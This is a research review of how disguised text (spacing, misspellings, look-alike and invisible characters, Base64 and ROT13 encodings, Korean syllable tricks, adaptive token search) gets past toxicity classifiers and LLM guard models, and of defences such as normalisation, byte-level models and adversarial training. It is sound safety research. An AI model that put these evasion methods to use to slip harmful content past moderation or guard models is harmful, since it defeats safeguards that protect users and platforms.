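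Zhang and colleagues also controlled for the wrapper text. In tests of encoded prompts, researchers often surround the encoded part with a note to tell the model about the encoding and ask it to work with it. Zhang and colleagues put that note around plain text and found that on two of the four models, the note did more than the altered characters to shrink the harm gap. Without this control, the note's effect would have been attributed to the characters.

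### What else moves the figures

The threshold can matter more than the disguise. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, has strict and loose settings, which work rather like low and high thresholds. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter version caught 94.6% of harmful requests in the strict setting and 78.3% in the loose one. Switching to the loose setting raised the false negative rate by 16 points without any disguise, whereas spacing added nine in the Joint Research Centre's test. The loose setting was still more accurate overall, at 91.3% against 85.7%, because it made fewer mistakes on harmless requests.

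Results also depend on which prompts a study counts. Bassani and Sanchez counted every unsafe prompt that got through, including those the model missed in plain form. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, counted a success only if the classifier blocked the plain version and passed the altered one. They also measured how often a classifier changes its answer when given the same input twice, because this inconsistency explains some apparent evasions. Rewording adds to this inconsistency. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models frequently changed their verdicts on paraphrases that kept the meaning and weren't designed to evade anything.

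Trying several kinds of camouflage on the same prompt gets more unsafe prompts past a classifier than trying one. Llama Guard 3 8B missed between 2% and 22% of the unsafe prompts, depending on which of the six kinds was used, but 32% got through in at least one of their six versions. (The paper's text gives 30%, but its table gives 32%.) On average across all 15 models, a single kind of camouflage succeeded 18% of the time, and at least one of the six succeeded 42% of the time.

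More tries help less than one might expect because they tend to succeed on the same prompts. If the six kinds of camouflage had worked independently on Llama Guard 3 8B, the combined rate would have been 44%. The best-of-several rate applies when a user can retry and see what gets through, as on a forum where blocked comments don't appear. The single-try rate fits better for somebody who makes one attempt or misspells a word by accident. Bassani and Sanchez didn't calculate a best-of-several rate for the safe prompts, so no harm gap is available for it.

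These are all fixed tests, in which the tester prepares the disguises in advance and applies the same ones to every model. In an adaptive test, the tester adjusts the input based on how the classifier responds, and the classifier can do much worse. Granite Guardian 3 2B missed none of the unsafe prompts under any typo or camouflage, but it missed 41% when Bassani and Sanchez had a search program add one token to each prompt, chosen using the model's internal values. The average miss rate for all 15 models under this search was 44.5%. Outsiders can't run this search on a closed service because they don't have access to those values.

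Other kinds of defence have also done badly in adaptive tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive methods succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. Defences with low failure rates on fixed tests failed up to 50% of the time on adaptive ones. These results probably overstate the difference, because the fixed tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used only 40, which the researchers had picked because they were vulnerable.

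A fixed test is useful for comparing disguises because every model gets the same ones. It can't show how a classifier would hold up against someone who keeps trying different disguises, so a low miss rate is only weak evidence that the classifier is robust. A high miss rate is still strong evidence of a weakness.

Finally, a miss counts as evasion only if the model behind the classifier can read the text. Bassani and Sanchez note that most language models can read these disguises, but they didn't check this prompt by prompt. Zhang and colleagues did, and found that their four chat models could decode 88% to 98% of the text in look-alike letters, but that none could read Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Mistral refused every prompt in a bold mathematical alphabet, harmful or not, because it couldn't read them. These are small models, and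 a larger one might do better. ROT13's 75% is therefore an upper limit on evasion, and the true figure depends on the model behind the classifier.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

SimpleSafetyTests has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on its prompts or very similar ones. This benchmark contamination would make the 7% starting figure too low. It could also make some disguises look weaker than they are, if a model's training data included them.

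Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. The most accurate model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The other models that Young lists also did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 45.6 percentage points.

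Some of these drops are largely due to the different mix of prompts in the two sets. The public set contained 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, whereas the new set contained 135 harmful and only 10 harmless ones. A model that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores much better on the public set even if it is equally bad at spotting harm in both. For example, Llama Guard 3 8B's overall accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but its accuracy on harmful prompts, calculated from Young's totals, fell only from about 22% to about 19%.

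The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B gives about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. The small sample can't explain a drop this large, since Young puts the margin of error for the new prompts at 8.2 points either way.

It's less clear that contamination caused it. Besides being unseen, the new prompts put harmful requests in a professional setting, such as research or corporate security, while many of the public ones were blunt. That makes them closer to veiled wording than to misspelling, and they may be hard for any classifier, whether or not it has seen them before. Young also wrote them with particular weaknesses in mind, and he accepts that contamination remains unproven. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts in the same blunt style as the public ones.

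Bassani and Sanchez placed safe and unsafe prompts in a template from an earlier paper, and Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged all of them. When they reworded the template but kept its logic, the model missed between 55% and 98% of the unsafe prompts, depending on the version. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned the original template's wording in training.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a starker case, in which a detector called protectai-v2 got a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, where it flagged none of the harmful ones. This doesn't necessarily show memorisation, as *GuardNet* concludes, because protectai-v2 is designed to find prompt injection, and JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly direct requests without any injected instructions.

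The choice of prompts can affect results more than any other factor. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of the plain prompts in the Joint Research Centre's study but misclassified 78% of Young's harmful prompts. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024), compared 18 defences and also found that results depended heavily on the style of attack. On unfamiliar attacks, simple baselines could compete with many advanced defences.

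### Newer guard models

The models in the Joint Research Centre's study were all available by early 2025. The best evidence on their successors is from Russian. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, compared 15 guard models on Russian prompts in plain form and after eight fixed changes. Some of the changes were fairly drastic, such as typing with the wrong keyboard layout, and others were as mild as putting everything in lower case. These are the results for five of the models:

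| Guard model | Harmful prompts missed: plain | Disguised | Harmless prompts flagged: plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 10% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |

Disguise raises the miss rate of the top three by only six to eight points. Llama Guard 4's miss rate falls when the text is disguised, but its results on harmless prompts suggest that it flags disguised text more readily whether or not the text is harmful, as the Granite Guardian models did with character substitutions.

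It is hard to say how much disguise raises the rate at which harmless prompts are flagged, because the disguised and plain groups don't match. The disguised prompts are versions of 450 prompts, while the plain group contains 4,234. Oblakov and colleagues' own guard flagged 5.3% of those 450 in plain form but only 1.6% of the whole plain group, so the 450 are harder to classify even without disguise. Part of Llama Guard 4's rise from 7% to 24% may therefore come from the choice of prompts. Comparing the same prompts with and without disguise would isolate the effect of disguise.

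Oblakov and colleagues separate the results by type of change only for their own guard. It missed 4% of plain harmful prompts, 14% of those with random capital letters and 31% of those rewritten in informal language. This fits the earlier finding that rewording hurts detection more than altering characters does. But the guard's training data included random capitals and not informal rewriting, which may partly explain the difference.

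The guard's developers also built the test, and five of the test's eight changes to the text also appeared in the guard's training data. On another of their Russian test sets, the guard caught 99.9% of attacks, but at least 27% of that set overlaps with the guard's training data. The figures for the other companies' models are easier to trust. All the changes were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how well any of the 15 models would handle an attacker who adapts the text to get past it.

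Smaller tests from 2026 also show that disguise still works. *Baszta* (2026) reports that six character-level changes reversed 8.7% of a Polish safety classifier's verdicts. Verdicts can flip in either direction, so this isn't a false negative rate. Classifiers still miss encoded text much more often. A new guard described in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) caught only 7% of harmful prompts in Base64 when nothing decoded the text first.

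Using a far more capable model as the classifier might help. Li and colleagues compared five general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with Jev, a specialised classifier from TypeSafe AI. The language models flagged 9% to 17% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and Jev flagged 27%. In an adaptive test on 50 harmful requests, a search found a version that got past GPT-6 Astra for 11 of them and past Jev for 5, though Li and colleagues note that a difference of this size could be chance. GPT-6 Astra is one of the strongest models available, but it still missed too many requests to call the problem solved.

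The more capable models are also slower. Jev answers in 0.7 seconds, while the language models take between 4 and 24 seconds, a long wait for a check that runs before every reply. But Jev's speed also helps attackers, since the adaptive search ran about eight times faster against it.

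## Spacing, misspelling and look-alike characters

When Bassani and Sanchez put spaces between the letters of each keyword, the average miss rate of the 15 guard models they tested rose by nine percentage points. A person can read "i d i o t" almost as easily as "idiot", but a classifier may miss it because it splits the two strings into different tokens and was trained mostly on examples with the normal spelling.

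### How one letter changes the tokens

A common word like "idiot" usually takes up one or two tokens. Those tokens appear in many training comments that people labelled toxic, and each example slightly adjusts the numbers attached to them. "Idiiot" is normally too rare to be in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments. The same fragments appear in "idiom", "audio" and "carrot", so they have hardly any association with insults.

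Which fragments come out depends on the tokenizer. There are three main ways of building a vocabulary, each with its own rule for cutting words:

- Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters or bytes, joins the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large body of text, and repeats this thousands of times. To cut a new word, it splits the word into characters and applies the same joins in the order it learned them. RoBERTa, a widely used successor to BERT, works this way.
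- WordPiece, which BERT uses, also joins pairs, but it favours pairs that occur together more often than the frequency of their parts would predict. It cuts a word by taking the longest piece that matches from the left, then the longest piece that matches what remains, and so on.
- The unigram method starts with far too many pieces, gives each one a probability, and discards those that contribute least. It cuts a word in whichever way gives the highest product of probabilities. XLM-R, a multilingual model, uses this method.

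Suppose a toy vocabulary contains the four distinct letters of "idiot" and five longer pieces, which byte-pair encoding learned in this order: "id", "ot", "io", "idi" and "idiot". In the unigram method, each single letter has a probability of 0.05, and the longer pieces have probabilities of 0.02 for "id", 0.03 for "ot", 0.01 for "io", 0.0002 for "idi" and 0.0001 for "idiot".

| Method | "idiot" | "idiiot" | "i d i o t" |
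|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | idiot | idi + i + ot | i + d + i + o + t |
| WordPiece | idiot | idi + io + t | i + d + i + o + t |
| Unigram | idiot | id + i + i + ot | i + d + i + o + t |

Byte-pair encoding joins "o" and "t" into "ot" before it can form "io". WordPiece takes "idi" and then "io", which leaves a single "t". The unigram method selects four pieces because the product of their probabilities, 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.03, is five times that of "idi" + "i" + "ot". Spaces have the same effect under all three methods because the software normally splits text at spaces first and never joins letters across them.

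Real classifiers also have different vocabularies of word pieces, so a misspelling that barely affects one classifier's score may prevent another from detecting the word. This probably explains some of the wide variation between guard models.

A classifier may still recognise a word that has been broken up. The network's layers combine neighbouring tokens, and they can learn that idi + i + ot means the same as "idiot" if the training data contain enough similar spellings. The rest of the comment may also be hostile enough to flag. Perspective's newer model starts from bytes instead of a fixed vocabulary, so an extra "i" leaves the other five letters intact, but the model still has to learn that "idiiot" and "idiot" mean the same thing.

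The software that prepares the text can matter as much as the model. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Perturbations in the Wild* that accented letters made RoBERTa classifiers misclassify at least 99% of the harmful texts they had classified correctly, compared with at most 13% for BERT classifiers. Their version of BERT removes accents from the text before splitting it into tokens, whereas RoBERTa keeps them.

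### Visible and invisible changes

Readers can see most character changes, such as the spaces in "i d i o t", the full stop in "id.iot", the extra letter in "idiiot" and the digit in "idi0t", and they can usually tell that the writer was avoiding a filter.

Other changes are hard or impossible to see. The Ukrainian letter "і" looks the same as the Latin "i" in most fonts, but computers store the first as character number 1110 and the second as number 105. A zero-width character takes up no space, so a word can contain one and look normal.

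A tokenizer processes the stored characters, so a change can affect it even when a person can't see the difference. It may turn a letter from another alphabet into a rare token or several bytes. If a character isn't in WordPiece's vocabulary, WordPiece replaces the whole word with an "unknown" marker, and the model gets no trace of the original. Some tokenizers delete zero-width characters first, so adding them to a word has no effect.

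Whether a disguise is visible matters much more to a human reader than to a classifier. Visible disguises take some effort to read and may alert a moderator, while invisible ones do neither. But software can easily spot a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word, and there is rarely an innocent reason for one. Zero-width characters are harder to judge because they have ordinary uses, such as joining several emoji into one or controlling how Persian letters connect.

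### The 2017 test of Perspective

Researchers at the University of Washington ran the best-known test of misspelled insults, using Perspective. They posted their paper four days after Perspective's demonstration website opened to the public on 23 February 2017, according to Tech Xplore's *Security researchers show Google's anti-internet troll AI platform is easily deceived* (2017).

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine phrases about climate change, Brexit and the US election from the examples on the Perspective website. They altered the insulting words by doubling or swapping letters, inserting full stops, or spacing out the letters. The original phrases had toxicity scores between 79% and 91%, and the altered versions scored between 2% and 20%. One comment about climate change ended with "you're an idiot",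 and changing the last word to "idiiot" lowered its score from 84% to 20%.

In the same paper, Hosseini and colleagues also changed the ending to "you're not an idiot". This reversed the meaning but lowered the score by only 11 points, to 73%, whereas adding one letter to the insult had lowered it by 64 points. The score evidently depended heavily on whether the model recognised the word, and much less on the sentence's meaning. A change that lowered the score in one phrase also tended to do so in others, which fits this explanation.

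The test doesn't show how often misspelling worked, even in 2017, because it used only nine phrases and the researchers tried different changes until the score fell. They also noted that Perspective was "somewhat robust" to random misspellings of toxic words, so an ordinary typo would probably have lowered the score less than these examples suggest. Jigsaw has since replaced the model, so the result is now only of historical interest.

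### Spacing in five older classifiers

By 2022, the effect of spacing depended largely on what the software did before classification. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, tested five classifiers on a public set of tweets. Their main experiment replaced whole words, which reduced the share of offensive tweets caught by 11 to 46 percentage points. They also tried two simple changes to spacing, with these results:

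| Classifier | Offensive tweets caught: plain | Space after every character | All spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NULI (based on BERT) | 61% | 67% | 67% |
| Vradivchev (based on BERT) | 69% | 61% | 61% |
| MIDAS (three older networks) | 66% | 15% | 0% |
| Perspective | 68% | 66% | 34% |
| List of offensive words | 54% | 54% | 54% |

Changing the spacing had no effect on the word list, by far the simplest of the five classifiers. Rusert and colleagues explain that the software for the word list and the two BERT classifiers included a step that worked out where words begin and end. MIDAS lacked this step and missed every tweet without spaces. In a similar test, adding the step to MIDAS recovered about half of the loss.

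NULI caught more offensive tweets after their spacing was changed than before. There were no harmless tweets disguised the same way, so we can't tell whether it recognized the offensive content or just flagged strange-looking text.

Perspective seems to have improved at handling added spaces, though the tests are too different to compare directly. In 2017, spacing out one word lowered a phrase's toxicity score from 79% to 17%. In this study, spacing out entire tweets lowered Perspective's performance by only two percentage points, but removing the spaces between words still halved the share it caught.

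Look-alike characters caused an average loss of 37 points, which fell to 7 when the software first converted them back to standard letters. All of these classifiers are several years old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but preparing the text still matters for any model that receives tokens.

### Nine detectors near chance

In December 2024, Kang, Xu and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*. They disguised comments from one of Jigsaw's public datasets in nine ways, producing about 38,000 texts. Half were toxic and half were harmless, and they disguised both halves in the same way, so a detector that flagged every odd-looking text would score only 50%, the same as guessing.

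The nine detectors lost between 10 and 45 percentage points of accuracy on average. ToxBERT lost the least, but this is less impressive because it was only 72% accurate on plain text and had less accuracy to lose. Llama 3 lost the most. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 40%, which is worse than guessing, and Kang and colleagues don't explain why.

These averages include two changes that add text around the comment and one that uses abbreviations. The table shows the six changes that alter a word's characters, for two commercial services and the multilingual version of Detoxify. Each cell gives accuracy on the plain texts, then on the disguised versions.

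| Change | Perspective | OpenAI's moderation service | Detoxify, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted | 87% → 77% | 82% → 66% | 88% → 60% |
| Letters repeated | 85% → 65% | 82% → 52% | 85% → 59% |
| Letters swapped | 86% → 70% | 77% → 61% | 86% → 56% |
| Letters removed | 85% → 61% | 76% → 56% | 84% → 57% |
| Look-alike characters | 94% → 65% | 92% → 51% | 92% → 83% |
| Letters masked with symbols | 88% → 63% | 85% → 59% | 88% → 59% |

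OpenAI's service did worst on look-alike characters, where its accuracy fell from 91.65% on the plain versions to 50.77%, which is close to guessing. Detoxify kept most of its accuracy on the same texts, possibly because its tokenizer converts many decorative letter forms into ordinary ones, but the study doesn't examine this. The "look-alike" label also covers visible changes, such as the digit in "idi0t", so the 50.77% figure doesn't specifically measure the effect of invisible changes.

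The losses are probably larger than they would be on ordinary disguised comments. Kang and colleagues kept a disguised text only if it got past a detector, and otherwise disguised it again. They also used Perspective to help choose which words to change, which may have put Perspective at a particular disadvantage. A dataset made this way is useful for finding weaknesses but exaggerates how often a disguise works.

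*ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same scores as the 2024 study for the detectors that both papers include, so its table isn't an independent replication. It adds two detectors, which averaged 56% and 58%. The detectors from the 2024 study are also outdated.

### Korean offers different disguises

Hangul, the Korean alphabet, allows disguises that English spelling does not. It groups letters into square blocks, one for each syllable, and computers usually store a whole block as one character. The word 바보 (*babo*), meaning "fool", has two blocks, *ba* and *bo*. Moving the second *b* to the end of the first block gives 밥오 (*bab-o*), which sounds the same when read aloud. Both stored characters are now different, so a tokenizer that works with blocks produces none of the original word's tokens.

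In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected disguises of this sort from Korean text on travel and map websites such as Agoda and Google Maps. They sorted the disguises into five classes and used the resulting rules to build KOTOX, a dataset of 6,882 pairs of neutral and toxic sentences with disguised versions of both. Their English comparisons give a rough idea of each class.

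| What the writer changes | Korean example | Nearest English equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, while keeping the sound | 바보 → 밥오 ("fool") | "krazy kat" |
| Letters, while keeping the appearance | 멍멍이 → 댕댕이 ("doggy") | "h@te sp33ch" |
| Script or language | 공부 → Gongbu ("study") | "see you mañana" |
| Order or spacing of syllables | 오랜만에 → 오만랜에 ("after a long time") | "fnuny sentnece" |
| Decoration around the words | Hearts, brackets and faces | "fool" in ornamental brackets |

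The second example works because the blocks 멍 and 댕 look alike, although they sound different. The third depends on Korean readers knowing the Latin alphabet, so it would be much less useful to writers whose audience knows only one script.

Lee and colleagues trained three classifiers on the plain Korean sentences and tested them on both plain and disguised ones. XLM-R's F1 score fell from 95 on plain text, the best of the three, to 54 on disguised text. A RoBERTa model fell from 92 to 70, and HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on abusive Reddit posts, fell from 77 to 66. XLM-R is multilingual, but its training on Korean text evidently didn't prepare it for these spellings.

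HateBERT may have lost less because of its tokenizer. The usual uncased BERT tokenizer splits Korean syllable blocks into letters as a side effect of removing accents, so 바보 and 밥오 would still share most of their pieces. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

KOTOX is a hard test because each disguised sentence combines two to four classes of change. This also makes it difficult to tell which class causes the most errors. After training on disguised sentences, HateBERT misclassified 27% of sentences with sound-based changes and 35% of sentences with reordered or respaced syllables, but many of these sentences contained other changes too.

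### How much disguise readers tolerate

Heavy disguise can defeat its purpose by making a message too hard to read. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, give three versions of a nine-word sentence, with asterisks covering letters in every word, in four words, or in two. The heaviest disguise would turn a milder comment into something like "Y** *re j*st s*lly". They argue that few readers would put up with this, but they didn't test how well people understood the three versions.

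They measured how much a writer gains by disguising more words. They asked three people which words they would disguise in 100 hateful posts and built a word list from the answers. They then used the list to alter one word per post, and tested 12 kinds of classifier against 12 kinds of disguise. F1 fell by 13% on average, compared with 16% when they disguised every word of more than three letters. Altering one random word lowered F1 by only 3%.

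So most of the effect came from altering a single well-chosen word, which readers could easily work out from the rest of the sentence. This makes the trade-off weaker, at least for posts that contain an obvious slur or swear word. On another dataset, which had fewer swear words, disguising every word reduced F1 by 35%, while altering one word reduced it by at most 13%, perhaps because the hatred was often in the sentence as a whole rather than in a single word.

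Some disguises are about equally hard for people to read but affect classifiers differently. Putting hyphens between all the letters of a word lowered classifier performance more than underscores did on three of the four datasets. Aggarwal and Zesch suspect that how models handle parts of words explains some of these differences, but they didn't investigate it.

The best evidence about readers comes from KOTOX, in which three native Korean speakers tried to restore 500 disguised sentences to their normal spelling. They averaged 82 on a measure of how closely the characters match the original, where 100 is perfect. A Qwen2.5 model trained on the task scored 36. GPT-4.1, which saw five examples first, scored 53 on the full test set. Stronger models now exist, but the result confirms that people could understand text with several kinds of disguise at once, which capable models often couldn't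 restore.

Other checks are weaker:

- Kang and colleagues asked three master's students to compare disguised texts with the originals, and they gave an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for keeping the meaning. Seeing the original makes this much easier.
- *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) reports an average readability of 3.94 out of 5 for eight kinds of disguise in Chinese. Four people rated the sentences, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 3.
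- Rusert and colleagues had people judge 50 tweets with replaced words. Readers found 70% of them easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals, but thought that only 62% fully kept their meaning.

Replacing words left those tweets almost as readable as before, but more than a third no longer meant quite the same thing. Changing characters should preserve meaning better because the original word is still there, but it can also turn one word into another. Le and colleagues give the example of "dumb" becoming "dub".

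None of these studies made the disguise gradually heavier and measured what readers understood at each step. One altered word is usually readable and a sentence full of asterisks usually isn't, but it is unclear how much disguise makes text unreadable. The limit probably depends on the audience, since regular users of a forum learn its spellings.

### Disguises that people really use

Most of the tests above used software to create the disguises, but people often disguise words differently. Le and colleagues searched more than 18 million sentences from social media, news comments and other sources, and found over 600,000 altered spellings. People repeated letters ("diiirty"), added hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), used capitals in the middle of words, and spelled words by sound ("republikan").

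They then checked whether machine-made disguises of offensive words occurred in real comments. For one program that imitates typing errors, at least 50 Reddit users had written 126 of its 244 variants, or 52%, but only 7% of its variants appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments. For programs that used accents or look-alike characters, at most 0.3% of variants appeared in the news comments. The large losses on look-alike characters may therefore concern a disguise that ordinary commenters rarely use, although a few determined people could still use it often.

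Le and colleagues put spellings from real users into 200 toxic comments at random. Perspective's reported precision fell from 95% to 90% with a quarter of each comment altered, and to 82% with half altered. All the comments were toxic, so "precision" here presumably means the share that Perspective caught. The figure fell to 12% when a search program picked the changes. As in the 2017 test, random misspelling did much less damage than changes chosen to lower the score.

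Two later projects make such spellings available for testing. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) is a searchable database of them and reports that Perspective loses accuracy on altered text. *NoisyHate* (2023) is a benchmark for which people judged whether a human would have written each disguise. Their instructions gave "countrrry" as a likely example and "coll" for "cool" as an unlikely one.

Kang and colleagues (2026) found that their detector did better on the real disguises in *NoisyHate* than on their machine-made ones, and concluded that real disguises are milder. Results in Korean suggest the opposite. Lee and colleagues collected 144 disguised reviews from travel and map websites and asked three language models trained on KOTOX to restore them. All three scored lower on character matching for the real reviews than for KOTOX, with one falling from 36 to 22. The models had an advantage on KOTOX because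 they had trained on its rules, but the real reviews were clearly not easy. Whether machine-made tests exaggerate the problem may therefore depend on the language and on how much effort writers put into their disguises.

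## Cleaning the text and training on disguised text

A classifier that misses "s1lly" may do better if software restores the spelling first, if the model processes individual characters instead of word pieces, or if its training data include disguised insults. Researchers have also tried to prove that small edits to a text can't change the label a classifier gives it.

### Cleaning the text first

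Normalisation converts a text to a standard form before it reaches the classifier. Much of it relies on tables from the Unicode Consortium, which assigns a number to every character computers use.

Suppose someone disguises the last word of "You're just silly" in five ways at once. The "s" is a full-width letter, a wide version made for use alongside Chinese and Japanese text. The "i" is Ukrainian, there is an invisible character before the "y", the word has an extra "l", and there are spaces between the letters. Cleaning could go like this:

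| Step | The word afterwards |
|---|---|
| Before cleaning | ｓ і l l l y |
| Convert variant letters to a compatibility form | s і l l l y (the "s" is now ordinary) |
| Delete invisible characters | s і l l l y (looks the same, but has one character fewer) |
| Replace look-alikes using a table of confusable characters | s i l l l y (the "i" is now Latin) |
| Rejoin spaced letters | sillly |
| Correct the spelling | silly |

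The classifier then receives the ordinary word. In tests by Rusert and colleagues, converting look-alike characters this way restored most of the lost performance.

Every step can also damage harmless text. Unicode's compatibility forms replace full-width, bold and raised characters with plain ones, so "2⁵" becomes "25". The Unicode Consortium warns against applying these forms blindly to arbitrary text. They don't change the Ukrainian "і", because it is a separate letter and not a variant of the Latin one, so the example also needs a table of confusable characters.

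Its table of confusable characters is even less suitable for restoring spelling. The Consortium made it to check whether two strings look alike, such as a real web address and a fake one. The table replaces "m" with "rn", so "modem" and "modern" come out the same. It also replaces the digit 1 with a lower-case "l", which turns "s1lly" into "sllly". An operator could write a rule that turns 1 into "i" and 0 into "o", but it would also turn "Room 101" into "Room ioi". Replacing every Cyrillic letter would garble ordinary Ukrainian, so it is safer to replace them only in words that mix alphabets.

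Rejoining letters requires the software to guess where words begin. A simple rule that joins runs of single letters turns "Am I s i l l y?" into "Am Isilly?" Deleting all the spaces is worse, because it creates new matches across word boundaries. "Basil lychee sorbet" becomes "basillycheesorbet", which contains "silly". Removing accents can also create false matches, as in Spanish, where *año* ("year") becomes *ano* ("anus").

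Spelling rules also have to miss some disguises to avoid damaging ordinary words. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, shortened only runs of more than three identical letters. Their rule turned "stupiiiiddddd" into "stupid" but left "iidiot" unchanged. A rule that shortened every double letter would have fixed "iidiot" but also turned "good" into "god". Other disguises contain no misspelling to correct, such as "duck" in place of a swear word, and only the context shows whether the writer meant the bird.

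An operator can score both the original and the cleaned copy and keep the higher score, so that a bad correction can't hide an insult the classifier would catch in the original. As with overlapping windows, the extra score gives harmless text another chance to be wrongly flagged. It also doubles the classifier's computation.

Cleaning is still the obvious first step because it works with any classifier and needs no retraining. It works best on changes that can sensibly be reversed in only one way, such as full-width letters. Its main weakness is that somebody has to write a rule for each kind of disguise, and Kurita and colleagues point out that people can easily get around fixed rules.

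### Models that read letters or bytes

A model that reads characters doesn't need a rule for every misspelling, because it can learn which spellings resemble each other. The model that Lees and colleagues built for Perspective reads bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter or a digit takes one byte, so "silly" and "s1lly" share four of their five bytes.

Single bytes carry little meaning, and a text contains a lot of them. The model therefore has a learned tokenizer, which groups bytes in a way that training can adjust:

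1. The software turns each byte into a list of numbers and mixes it with the lists of neighbouring bytes.
2. It divides the text into blocks of one byte, then separately into blocks of two, three and four bytes, and combines the numbers within each block.
3. Every position in the text now belongs to four blocks, one of each size. A small network gives each block a raw score, and the software rescales the four scores so that they add up to 1.
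4. The software adds the four blocks together in those proportions.
5. It averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence.

For example, raw scores of 0, 1, 2 and 1 for the four block sizes would give them weights of about 7%, 20%, 53% and 20%, so the three-byte block would count most at that position. Unlike an ordinary tokenizer, which cuts a word in only one way, the learned tokenizer blends several ways of cutting it, and training adjusts the blend to help the model recognise toxic comments.

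Lees and colleagues tested this on English comments from the Civil Comments dataset. They replaced letters with readable substitutes, such as "4" or "@" for "a", and raised the probability of replacing each letter from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points. Vowels could also become asterisks or disappear. They compared their byte model with the older Perspective, a BERT model and mT5-small, a multilingual model that uses word pieces. All four performed about equally well on plain text and got worse as the probability rose, but the byte model was the best at every level above 0%.

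The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. If two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the toxic comment ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 75.

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing models but can hide the effect of a disguise. If a disguise halves every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a forum with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would now miss all the toxic comments in the example.

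The byte model also learned more from training on disguised text. After further training on Civil Comments with 30% of the letters replaced, it reached an AUC of 86.0, which Lees and colleagues describe as a full recovery. The same training brought mT5-small to 84.5, still 2.1 points below its score on plain text.

These recoveries probably slightly overstate the benefit of training on disguised text. Neither model had been trained on Civil Comments before the extra training, so part of the gain may have come from learning how that dataset's annotators judge comments. A model trained on the plain version of the dataset would be a fairer baseline. The comparison between the two models is less affected, because both received the same extra training.

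The design had few drawbacks in normal use. On plain English comments from Perspective's own traffic, the larger version of the byte model had an AUC of 97.7, slightly below the 98.2 of a BERT model with a vocabulary made for comments. But across twelve languages, the byte model averaged 91.9 and the BERT model 84.0.

Speed was the bigger problem. Lees and colleagues found that adding the learned tokenizer to a plain byte model raised training speed from 18.3 to 26.5 steps per second, and removing the part of the network that generates text raised it to 32.9. The larger version, which Jigsaw deployed, trained at only 15.0 steps per second. It typically answered a request in about 200 milliseconds, while the smaller version took 45 milliseconds in a load test.

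Jigsaw launched the model in December 2021 for ten new languages and at first kept using the older models for English comments. A test of Perspective on English text from around that time may therefore not have measured the byte model.

Reading words letter by letter isn't enough by itself to catch disguised text. Kurita and colleagues tested a classifier built on ELMo, an older language model that reads this way, but the classifier hadn't been trained on the kind of disguise they used. On disguised Wikipedia comments, it lost 36% of its recall, the share of toxic comments that a classifier catches. BERT, which uses word pieces, lost 35%.

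Newer design changes to word-piece models have helped only a little. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) reports that deleting 15% of the characters in tweets lowered the F1 score of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier by 21.3 points, to 76.2. A version with extra network components lost 18.9 points.

### Training on disguised examples

In adversarial training, developers add disguised texts to the training data and keep the original labels. "S1lly" then appears in comments that people judged toxic, so the model learns to associate its fragments with insults, as it did with the ordinary spelling.

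Kurita and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance this recovers. They took words that often occur in toxic comments and scrambled them, misspelled them or inserted look-alike letters. They also repeated harmless phrases at the end of each comment to dilute the insult. These changes cut recall by more than half in three of the eight model-dataset combinations they tried.

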